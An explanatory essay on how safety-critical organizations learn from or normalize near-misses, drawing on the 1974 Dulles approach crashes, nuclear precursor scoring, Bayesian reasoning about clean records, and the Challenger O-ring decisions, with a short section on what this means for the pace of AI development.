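# Learning from near-misses and the normalization of deviance in safety-critical organizations

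## What a near-miss is and the two ways organizations respond

A near-miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, wholly or partly by chance. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical manufacturers and hospitals collect reports of near-misses because they can show how an accident would happen before anyone dies in one. Some organizations treat a near-miss as a warning and fix its cause. Others take the harmless outcome as proof that the system is safe, and gradually come to accept what they would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA, called this second pattern the normalization of deviance.

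### Two crews and one mountain

On the morning of December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles Airport because high crosswinds had stopped landings at National. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described what followed in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). While the aircraft was still 44 nautical miles from Dulles, the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that the crew could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude for a much later stage of the approach. The map view on their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a neighboring stretch of the route, but the side view showed only the 1,800-foot figure. During the descent the captain noticed the higher figure, discussed it with the crew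 and decided that it did not apply to them. The 727 hit the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, in cloud at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. That captain had also seen 1,800 feet on the chart's side view and descended about 25 nautical miles out. The crew landed without incident and realized how early they had descended only when they reviewed the chart on the ground. *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a newsletter issue from NASA ASRS, the national reporting system that grew out of the crash, identifies the airline as United. The crew reported the mistake through a program United had started that January, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment.

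United did investigate. Its representative contacted the Dulles tower of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA or to change its own procedures. It sent its crews a notice reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* records that nobody passed the warning to the other airlines.

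Luck may explain part of the difference between the two flights, since neither crew understood the clearance. If Flight 514 had held its target altitude of 1,800 feet, it would have cleared the point of impact by little more than 100 feet. The NTSB investigators thought that turbulence and the first officer's handling had probably caused it to sink below that altitude.

NASA responded differently when flight after flight of the Space Shuttle returned with damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Because the repairs seemed to work, managers came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

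### Near-miss, precursor, anomaly and baseline

A driver who brakes late for a red light and slides through an empty junction has had a *near-miss*. The worn brake pads are a *precursor*, an event or condition that forms part of a known or plausible path to an accident. A brake pedal that sinks further than the handbook allows is an *anomaly*, behavior of a system that departs from what its design or specification predicts. The *baseline* is the standard against which someone judges a new anomaly. The driver could use the handbook or the way the pedal felt last week. A driver who uses last week's pedal will never be much alarmed, since each week is only slightly worse than the one before. After a few months, the driver has to pump the pedal twice to stop and thinks of this as normal. This is a small-scale example of the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual process by which people in an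 organization come to accept as normal an anomaly that their own earlier standard would have rejected.

Near-misses and precursors overlap, and writers often don't distinguish between them. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop across several hazardous industries, defines a near-miss as a progression of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. It is a particularly severe precursor, or several precursors with one missing. The United flight fits this definition well. The clearance without an altitude, the incomplete side view and the early descent all occurred, and the plane would have crashed if the ground below had been high enough.

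Organizations must choose how severe an event has to be before it counts. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes the trade-off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the word "precursor" for events above a set level of severity. A high threshold like this can exclude dangerous events that nobody anticipated. A low threshold can swamp analysts with false alarms, and staff may conclude that the system has little value.

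The choice of baseline matters even more, because deviance becomes normalized when past behavior replaces the original requirements as the baseline. Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, criticized space engineers' habit of calling behavior "in family" when it resembles what they have seen before. Under the definitions some organizations used, any anomaly could become "in family" once someone had accepted or waived it, even if it did not meet the original requirements. Leveson and Katz's example was the foam that broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged the orbiter Columbia in 2003.

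Strictly following the specification would not solve the problem either. Leveson and Katz describe a life test in which one chip leaked under 2.5 milliamps, where the specification allowed 25 in total. The chip passed easily, but its leakage was very different from that of other chips cut from the same wafer, and failure analysis found a fault in it. They therefore proposed that engineers call behavior "in family" only if it meets the specification and also matches earlier samples, and that they group two events together only if the same mechanism produced both. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an engineer who does not know why the seal eroded or the foam came off cannot say that a new case has the same cause as an earlier one, however similar the damage looks.

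This process can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Columbia Magazine reports that Vaughan found in the archives that the agency had consistently followed its own decision procedure, although she had expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules.

### One event, two readings

Every near-miss is evidence that the defenses held and that they were nearly breached, and these conclusions suggest opposite responses. Both can be true of the same flight, and people at United drew both in October 1974. They saw enough danger to send every crew a notice, but they also found that their other pilots could read the chart and concluded that nothing further needed to change.

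Near-misses differ in what kept them from becoming accidents. About half an hour before Flight 514 crashed, another airliner approached Dulles from the northwest and received a similar clearance. Its pilot, far from the airport and with no altitude to go by, asked the controller for the minimum altitude at that position. The controller supplied it and offered a closely guided radar approach, and the aircraft landed safely. The defense that held was a pilot in doubt asking the controller, which the NTSB investigators thought any pilot should do. In the United case it is hard to name any defense that held. The controller did not intervene, the chart misled the captain, and the crew noticed nothing until they were on the ground.

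So the reassuring reading has some merit when a safeguard designed for the purpose caught the error, but very little when the terrain happened to be lower. Even when a safeguard worked, the reading is incomplete. The pilot's question protected one aircraft but didn't fix the ambiguous clearance, and Flight 514 received one with the same gap half an hour later.

Some engineers go further and deny that we can learn anything from the good outcome. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes an assumption in the nuclear and chemical industries, dating to the 1930s, that only chance separates a near accident from a real one. This is a useful working rule because it makes people look for causes whatever the outcome, but it overstates the role of chance. If a barrier stops nine errors in ten, those nine good outcomes are not luck, and an organization that ignores them will misjudge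 which barriers are worth keeping.

### Four steps, and where they fail

For an organization to learn from a near-miss, someone must notice the event and report it, others must interpret it as a warning, and someone must change something. Tamuz lists seven processes, from pooling data to spreading the results, and points out that in practice they loop back on one another. The four steps above are enough to locate most failures to learn, and the history of the Dulles approach contains an example of nearly every kind.

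Near-misses can be hard to notice. Pilots told the NTSB's public hearing that they had grown used to controllers steering them and often did not know exactly where they were relative to the high ground on their charts. A crew in that position could descend too early, land, and never learn of it. Other crews may have done this before October 1974, but nobody could know. Good engineering can also make near-misses harder to notice because, as Tamuz notes, redundant layers of protection can hide the signs of danger.

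Reporting depends mainly on what happens to the person who reports. Outside United's program, pilots and controllers had no formal system for telling the FAA about hazardous flight procedures around airports, and NTSB witnesses said people kept quiet because they feared punishment. Tamuz sees the same obstacle across industries, where managers who use the same data to find precursors and to discipline staff give staff a reason to disclose less.

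The FAA had heard about this hazard years before either flight but failed to interpret the warnings correctly. The US Air Force questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. On July 1, 1970, TWA, which later lost Flight 514, wrote to the FAA about clearances that came without an altitude and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study. That December it cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that there appeared to be some misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice in June 1971. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not been aware of any potential misunderstanding, but the investigators found that the evidence did not support this. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that some organizations fail to learn because they lack a system for remembering incidents, and the FAA of 1974 looks like a fair example.

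The last step, change, can fail even when everyone has understood the problem. By 1974 the controllers' handbook required altitude limits where the terrain made them necessary. But FAA witnesses maintained that the rule did not cover Flight 514, because the flight was not a "radar arrival", a term the handbook did not define. Tamuz gives two other cases. Hospital pharmacists caught prescribing errors and telephoned the junior doctors responsible to correct each one, but the pharmacy sent no summary of these errors to the doctors or to those who trained them. Analysts at the national aviation reporting system noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. Their data did not reach the right FAA officials, and no corrective action followed until after several accidents.

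At Dulles, the large changes also came after the deaths. FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* lists altitude limits in clearances of this type, an alert on controllers' radar, a ground-proximity alarm in every airliner, and an incident reporting system. The altitude limits closed the gap that TWA had described four years earlier.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once we know it, makes it easy to judge United and the FAA too harshly. The National Academy of Engineering committee warns that this bias also makes learning from precursors look simpler than it is. United's staff had one report, the flight had landed safely, and a group of pilots had read the chart correctly. The FAA had less excuse because it had received several warnings from different sources over seven years.

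These failures are hard to correct because, until an accident happens, they look the same from outside as each other and as safe operation. In November 1974, aircraft were landing at Dulles. That was equally consistent with a sound approach procedure, with crews who descended early and never noticed, with crews who noticed and said nothing, and with officials who had the reports and had set them aside. Counting reports would not have shown whether the approach was safe because, as Tamuz observes, the number of voluntary reports can rise or fall without any change in the underlying danger.

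### Why the question matters for AI

Industries that have become safe have few accidents to learn from. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022), learning only from rare events "means that learning only occurs rarely." Even when a bad accident does happen, the dramatic conversion to safety that follows is often short-lived, according to James Reason (1997). He held that a safety culture emerges gradually from the persistent use of practical measures.

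This bears on one argument for developing artificial intelligence at a pace that institutions can follow. The argument is that each generation of systems will fail in small ways first, and that developers, regulators and users will correct those failures before the systems become powerful enough to do great harm. It depends on institutions learning from small failures and not only from catastrophes. If they learn only from catastrophes, a slower pace gives them more time but few additional lessons. If they normalize small failures, the extra time could even do damage, because every failure that ends harmlessly becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Other reasons to go slowly, such as leaving more time for research, do not depend on institutions learning from small failures.

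AI may also be a harder case than aviation. The National Academy of Engineering committee thought it might be impossible to define precisely which precursors people should report in relatively new or immature technologies. Unlike the brake pedal, which had a handbook, a general-purpose AI model often has no specification exact enough to define an anomaly, which leaves whatever the developer accepted last time as the nearest available baseline.

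No single kind of evidence can show whether the assumption holds. Probability theory gives a standard for how far a careful reasoner should revise an estimate of danger after a near-miss, but it cannot show whether real organizations come close to that standard. Reconstructed accidents such as Dulles show in detail where a warning got lost, but investigators rarely write long reports about near-misses that somebody handled well, so the sample leans toward failure. Working reporting systems show the conditions under which people will admit to mistakes. Controlled experiments, unlike accident investigations, can hold a decision fixed and vary only its outcome, but their subjects are volunteers reading scenarios rather than organizations with schedules to meet. Statistical studies of whole industries come closest to answering the question itself, which is whether companies that have small failures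 go on to have fewer large ones, but it is hard to separate the effect of learning from everything else that changes over the same period. The record of AI developers in 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it is short and depends heavily on what the developers have chosen to disclose.

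## What a near-miss should teach: the statistical reasoning

Suppose a rocket keeps coming back from flights with damage its designers did not predict, as the Shuttle's boosters did. The engineers cannot tell whether this anomaly is harmless, with a 0.1% chance of an accident per flight, or dangerous, with a 10% chance. They have no reason to favor either view, so they start with even odds. The rocket then makes ten flights with the anomaly and lands safely every time. How much should this reassure them?

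### Ten safe landings

The engineers can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to compare how likely ten safe flights were under each view. If the anomaly is harmless, the chance of ten safe flights is 0.999^10, or about 99%. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Since the engineers began with even odds, the chance that the anomaly is dangerous is now 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.99), or about 26%.

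So the reassurance has a real basis, because the chance of danger has fallen by almost half. But the engineers also need to know the risk on the next flight. They have a 26% chance of facing a 10% risk and a 74% chance of facing a 0.1% risk, which gives an overall risk of about 2.7%, down from about 5% before the ten flights. The "harmless" view is now almost three times as likely to be right as the alternative, but 97% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong. A manager who asks only which view is more likely will probably approve the launch without learning that the chance of losing the rocket is about 1 in 37.

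A safe flight is weak evidence that the anomaly is harmless, because the rocket would land nine times in ten even if the anomaly were dangerous. Each safe flight multiplies the odds of danger by only about 0.9, and the engineers would need 45 in a row to bring the chance of danger below 1%. Learning this way is also risky, since the chance of at least one accident in the ten flights was about one in three at the outset.

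### What the damage adds

So far the engineers have used only the fact that the rocket landed after each flight, but they also inspected it afterwards. Suppose the damage they found over the ten flights is four times more likely if the anomaly is dangerous than if it is harmless. Finding that damage multiplies the odds of danger by four.

| What the engineers take into account | Chance that the anomaly is dangerous | Risk on the next flight |
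|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.1% |
| Ten safe landings | 26% | 2.7% |
| Ten safe landings and the damage | 58% | 5.9% |

They should now be more worried than when they started, even though every flight succeeded. The damage on any single flight need not look dramatic. If each flight's damage is only 1.15 times as likely under the dangerous view as under the alternative, and the flights count as independent evidence, ten flights together give the factor of four. At a ratio of about 1.11 per flight, the damage would cancel the reassurance from a safe landing.

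An organization should therefore record how close each event came to an accident, for instance how deep the erosion went and how much material remained. If it records only that the flight landed safely, it loses evidence that could outweigh the reassurance of a safe landing.

Engineers can dispute the starting odds, which the theorem does not supply. An engineer who began with a 10% suspicion of danger would end at about 14%, with a next-flight risk of 1.4%, a quarter of the figure in the table. But the same evidence should leave both engineers more worried than they were before the ten flights.

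### No accidents in n trials

The engineers can also ask, without using their two hypotheses, how high the accident rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of n flights without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For 24 flights, the number the Shuttle had completed before Challenger's last launch, the limit is 11.7%, so a perfect record of that length is compatible with an accident on more than one flight in ten.

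The limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 24 flights this gives 12.5%, nearly the same answer as before. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 clean flights, which a large airline makes in a few days but a rocket program may never reach.

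The upper limit is easy to misuse because it is the highest plausible rate, not the best estimate. Some analysts use it in later calculations to be cautious, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire. Suppose a hospital is choosing between an old device that fails 5% of the time and a new one that has had no failures in ten trials. The upper limit for the new device is 26%, so a manager who compares that with 5% will reject it, even if everything known about its design suggests that it is better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits.

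Assuming no prior knowledge does not help either, because there is more than one way to represent ignorance. A statistician who treats every accident rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand will expect a rate of 3.8% after 24 clean flights. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends using all the available information and then working with the full range of uncertainty: "It is better to be candid than conservative." For the rocket, the calculation should therefore include the inspection results.

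All these figures are valid only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones. If the next launch is colder, or if the damage has been growing, the clean record is weaker evidence about the launch's risk than the formula implies.

### How nuclear regulators score a near-miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The program estimates how close each event came to an accident. Sattison (2004) explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the program had an unusual advantage because the law already required nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, inspectors worked permanently on site, and compliance was "virtually absolute." For their first study, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

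To score an event, an analyst starts with a computer model of the plant that contains many branching sequences in which, for example, a pipe breaks, the emergency pumps start or fail to start, and the operators respond in time or too late. The analyst enters the failures that occurred as certain and gives the remaining equipment and people a realistic chance of failing, even if they performed well during the event. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have damaged the reactor core, which depends much less on luck than the actual outcome does.

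That method suits an event that actually disturbs the reactor, such as a loss of power. Where equipment was faulty but nothing put it to the test, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the thresholds:

- 1 in 1,000,000 for a precursor
- 1 in 10,000 for an "important" precursor
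- 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" precursor

For events that shut the reactor down, the lowest threshold is 1 in 1,000,000 or the plant's score for a lasting loss of its normal cooling, whichever is higher.

A storm in Iowa shows why the score is more informative than the outcome. On August 10, 2020, winds damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant. Both emergency diesel generators ran until operators restored outside power about 25 hours later, though debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water and operators had to bypass the strainer. Inspectors found that the equipment had responded as expected, with a few exceptions, and found no violations that were more than minor. Yet NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) gives the event a score of 8 in 10,000, just short of "significant". The plant had only those two generators and no neighboring reactor to draw power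 from, so if both had failed, it would have depended on its last reserves, which included portable pumps and generators. Without them, the score would have been about ten times higher.

Scores can also reveal dangers that people would miss by looking at faults one at a time. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only the stainless steel lining still held in the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The owner concluded that the crack responsible had probably been leaking for six to eight years. Later that year, staff found that debris could have blocked the sump that would have supplied water to the emergency cooling systems after a leak, and could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

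Although no accident had occurred, NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the chance of a small loss of coolant in the year before the discovery at 17%, against a normal 0.05%. It estimates that the faults together raised the chance of core damage that year by 6 in 1,000. Its best estimates for the sump and pump faults alone were increases of a few in a million each. These faults mattered because the corroded head made an accident in which the plant would need the sump and pumps much more likely. An organization that closes its reports one by one, each with a correct finding of low risk, can miss a combination like this.

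These scores are rough. NRC (2004) reports that the result for Davis-Besse ranged from the low thousandths to the low hundredths when the analysts varied their assumptions. A model also includes only the accident paths that somebody has thought of. Sattison reports that in 1990 the program scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyze or lacked information. Sattison considers a noteworthy event that does not fit the model a sign that the model may be inadequate, so a near-miss that analysts cannot score may be the most instructive kind.

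### Heinrich's triangle

Most organizations have no model of this kind, so they count events instead. The usual justification goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, who proposed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio is fixed, a company that reduces the many small events at the base will reduce deaths in proportion.

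For a single hazard this is reasonable. Most people who slip on a wet staircase get up unhurt, some bruise themselves and a few break a hip, so fewer slips will mean fewer broken hips. Heinrich's figures referred to accidents of the same kind. The reasoning becomes unreliable when a company adds different kinds of incidents together, because minor and catastrophic events often have different causes. A plant with 1,000 slips and two gas leaks a year could cut its total almost in half by repairing its stairs, without changing the chance of an explosion.

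Critics have also doubted Heinrich's numbers. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that the original records are no longer available, so nobody can check the numbers against them.

The nuclear scores allow a rough test of whether milder and more severe events occur in a fixed ratio, since analysts used essentially the same models for 1984, 1985 and 1986. In Sattison's figures, the number of precursors that scored between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 fell from 16 to 8 to 4 over those three years. The number in the band ten times less severe went from 8 to 14 to 8. Milder events were half as common as more severe ones in 1984 and twice as common in 1986. The counts are small and screening may have missed some minor events, but it is hard to see a fixed ratio in them.

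A simple count of precursors is an even poorer measure of risk in more recent data. US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) attributes about 65% of their total risk to two of them, one of which was the Duane Arnold storm. If the industry had prevented half of the other 72, it would have had 36 fewer precursors but removed less than a fifth of the risk.

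Some industries already report their most dangerous near-misses separately. IOGP, the oil and gas producers' association, publishes companies' accounts of "high potential" events in a supplement to its *Safety performance indicators* (2026). It also has a separate report series for process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions more than falls and cuts.

Counting is still useful. A rising number of slips on one staircase, for example, is a good reason to repair it. The ratio is most trustworthy when the same mechanism produced all the events, which is the condition Leveson and Katz set for grouping anomalies.

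### Samples of one or fewer

Some dangers produce too few events for statistics to be useful. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn when history "is not generous with experience." A sample of one might be a single crash, while a sample of fewer than one is a crash that almost happened or that people have only imagined.

"Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two broad strategies for learning from rare events. An organization can learn more from each event by collecting more detail about it and inviting people with different interests to interpret it. The rocket engineers did a little of this when they measured the damage instead of noting only that the rocket had landed. An organization can also treat near-misses and hypothetical accidents as extra experience, and ask what else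 could easily have happened. Precursor scoring is a mathematical version of the second strategy.

With both strategies, investigators can read too much into one event. Any incident has hundreds of details, most of which had nothing to do with its cause. An investigator who looks long enough will find some pattern among them, and there is no second incident to test it on. Imagining accidents is riskier still, because people tend to imagine the ones they already think likely.

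Using Bayes' theorem offers some protection, since people must state how plausible an explanation was before the event. Evidence that is four times as likely if a part is dangerous as if it is safe should raise a 50% suspicion to 80%, but a 1% suspicion only to about 4%. A 4% probability may well justify an inspection if lives are at stake, but it would not justify announcing that the cause is known and redesigning the part, which could introduce new faults into a sound design.

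Members of an organization, unlike a lone statistician, must agree on what an event meant before they can act on it together, and March and colleagues observe that this need can conflict with the need to interpret the event correctly. The belief that ten safe flights have proved a part safe may be false, but once shared, it is easy to teach to new staff and to build a launch schedule around. If several interpretations stay in circulation, someone is more likely to notice the mistake, but decisions become harder. March and colleagues offer no guaranteed solution, and caution that the methods they observed may produce neither agreement nor valid knowledge.

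## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage and foam strikes

NASA collected evidence that should have raised its estimate of danger. Ships recovered the Shuttle's boosters after almost every flight, and engineers took them apart and measured how far hot gas had eaten into the seals. They still repeatedly concluded that it was safe to launch. Most of what we know about those decisions comes from the memos and testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second orbiter, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described a similar history.

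### Two rubber rings

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases packed with solid fuel. Workers assembled the "field joints" between the cases at the launch site. At each joint, a tongue on the rim of one case fitted into a groove on the rim of the other, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty on the inside kept hot gas away from the rubber. The pressure at ignition was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air in front of it and forcing the primary O-ring into the gap within a fraction of a second. If the primary O-ring failed, the secondary one behind it was supposed to seal the joint. A similar pair of seals closed the joint at the nozzle.

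NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, originally expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings and so would not damage them.

The joint did not behave as designed in tests before its first flight. In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The sides of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although the engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint more tightly. The movement loosened the grip on the O-rings just when they needed to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. His branch chief argued the same in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol did not believe the movement would cause serious problems. NASA settled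 for larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the fit.

By December 1982, more tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had bent. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that even after the reclassification, they had expected both O-rings to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly.

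### From erosion to blow-by

| Flight | What engineers found | Official decision | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (STS-2) | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight | None stated |
| February 1984 (41-B) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Fly, accepting some erosion | A calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
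| January 1985 (51-C) | Gas had passed primary O-rings and heated a secondary one | Accept the risk | Earlier erosion, and trust in the backup |
| April 1985 (51-B) | A nozzle's primary O-ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | A formal bar on launching, which the project manager waived each time | Test results with a stricter leak check |
| January 1986 (51-L, Challenger) | A forecast of much colder O-rings than on any earlier flight | Launch | The 24 earlier flights |

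The 1981 erosion was the deepest engineers ever found on a primary O-ring in a recovered field joint. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Hardly anyone discussed the existing limit, so NASA did not set a new one at this stage.

The erosion limit was set after the flight of February 1984. Thiokol had concluded that small holes in the putty focused hot gas into a jet, and calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Nobody had expected the O-rings to burn, but headquarters relied on this margin of about 5% to approve the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion."

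Many of the holes in the putty came from a safety test. After stacking the cases, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty O-ring, so they raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, which punched more holes in the putty. The Commission's table of flights shows field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen, all of which had the higher pressure. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that each O-ring could seal.

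The flight of January 24, 1985, followed several nights of exceptional cold, and its O-rings were at 53°F at launch. When engineers opened the joints, they found that gas had blown past primary O-rings before the rings sealed, and had blackened the grease behind them. This is called blow-by. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, considered it far more serious than anything on earlier flights, because an O-ring erodes much faster when gas is flowing around it. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable."

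Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

The nozzle joint failure of April 1985 should have discredited the calculated limit on erosion. Thiokol had by then lowered the limit to 0.070 inches, and the actual erosion was more than twice that. Managers decided that the leak check, which had used only 100 pounds per square inch on that joint, had missed an O-ring that could never have sealed, and that a stronger check would prevent a repeat. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or explained the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row.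 Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required him to show that any new damage lay within "our experience base", which by then included a seal that had failed completely. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that if the analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too.

Some engineers had already reached that conclusion. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling's October report on the team working on a new seal began with the word "HELP!" But an August briefing to NASA headquarters covered the whole history of the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in the tracking system while the repair work continued. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he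 did so "because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy said was an error. As a result, the problem did not come up as an open constraint for Challenger, which launched five days later.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall to about 18°F overnight. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

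George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. That record is compatible with an accident rate of more than one flight in ten. Someone pointed out that an October 1985 flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had had much more, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

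Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs of the blackened grease. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. In a normal review the contractor had to show that the Shuttle was ready, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and nobody could prove that the joint would fail.

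Both sides were using past flights as their baseline. The engineers chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature anyone had tried, which made the limit look arbitrary. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued from the specification instead. He understood that the motor had to work between 40°F and 90°F, and said he could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold.

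The records also contained a better argument, which nobody made. The managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so temperature did not seem to matter. But a chart of damaged flights alone cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely. For that, we also need the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
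|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Engineers could inspect 23 of these flights, because the boosters from one warm flight sank. If temperature had made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage. This slightly overstates the evidence, since nobody chose the temperature dividing cold flights from warm ones in advance. The stronger leak check could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights came after its introduction. But among the fifteen flights with the stronger check, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times.

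Such an analysis could not have shown what would happen at 31°F, the Commission's figure for the joint's temperature at launch, but it would have been enough to answer the objection about the 75°F flight. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried one out.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan identified a five-step sequence that NASA repeated for years: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgment of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The nozzle failure of April 1985 fits this sequence well. Engineers found the eroded backup O-ring, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, analysts blamed the leak check, Mulloy waived the constraint, and the Shuttle flew and returned safely, which became evidence for the next review.

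Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons why nobody broke the sequence. One is the culture that formed among the engineers and managers who worked on the problem. The signals they received were often mixed. After damage on three flights in 1984, for example, the next two flights had none, which suggested that the problem was under control. Other signals looked weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, as with the cold of January 1985. Once damage became frequent, engineers saw it as routine and took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted. The group came to believe that the erosion was tolerable, and each safe landing reinforced that belief.

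Vaughan's second cause is production pressure. NASA depended on Congress for its budget every year, and keeping to the launch schedule helped secure it. Managers did stop flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem that the Shuttle seemed to be surviving.

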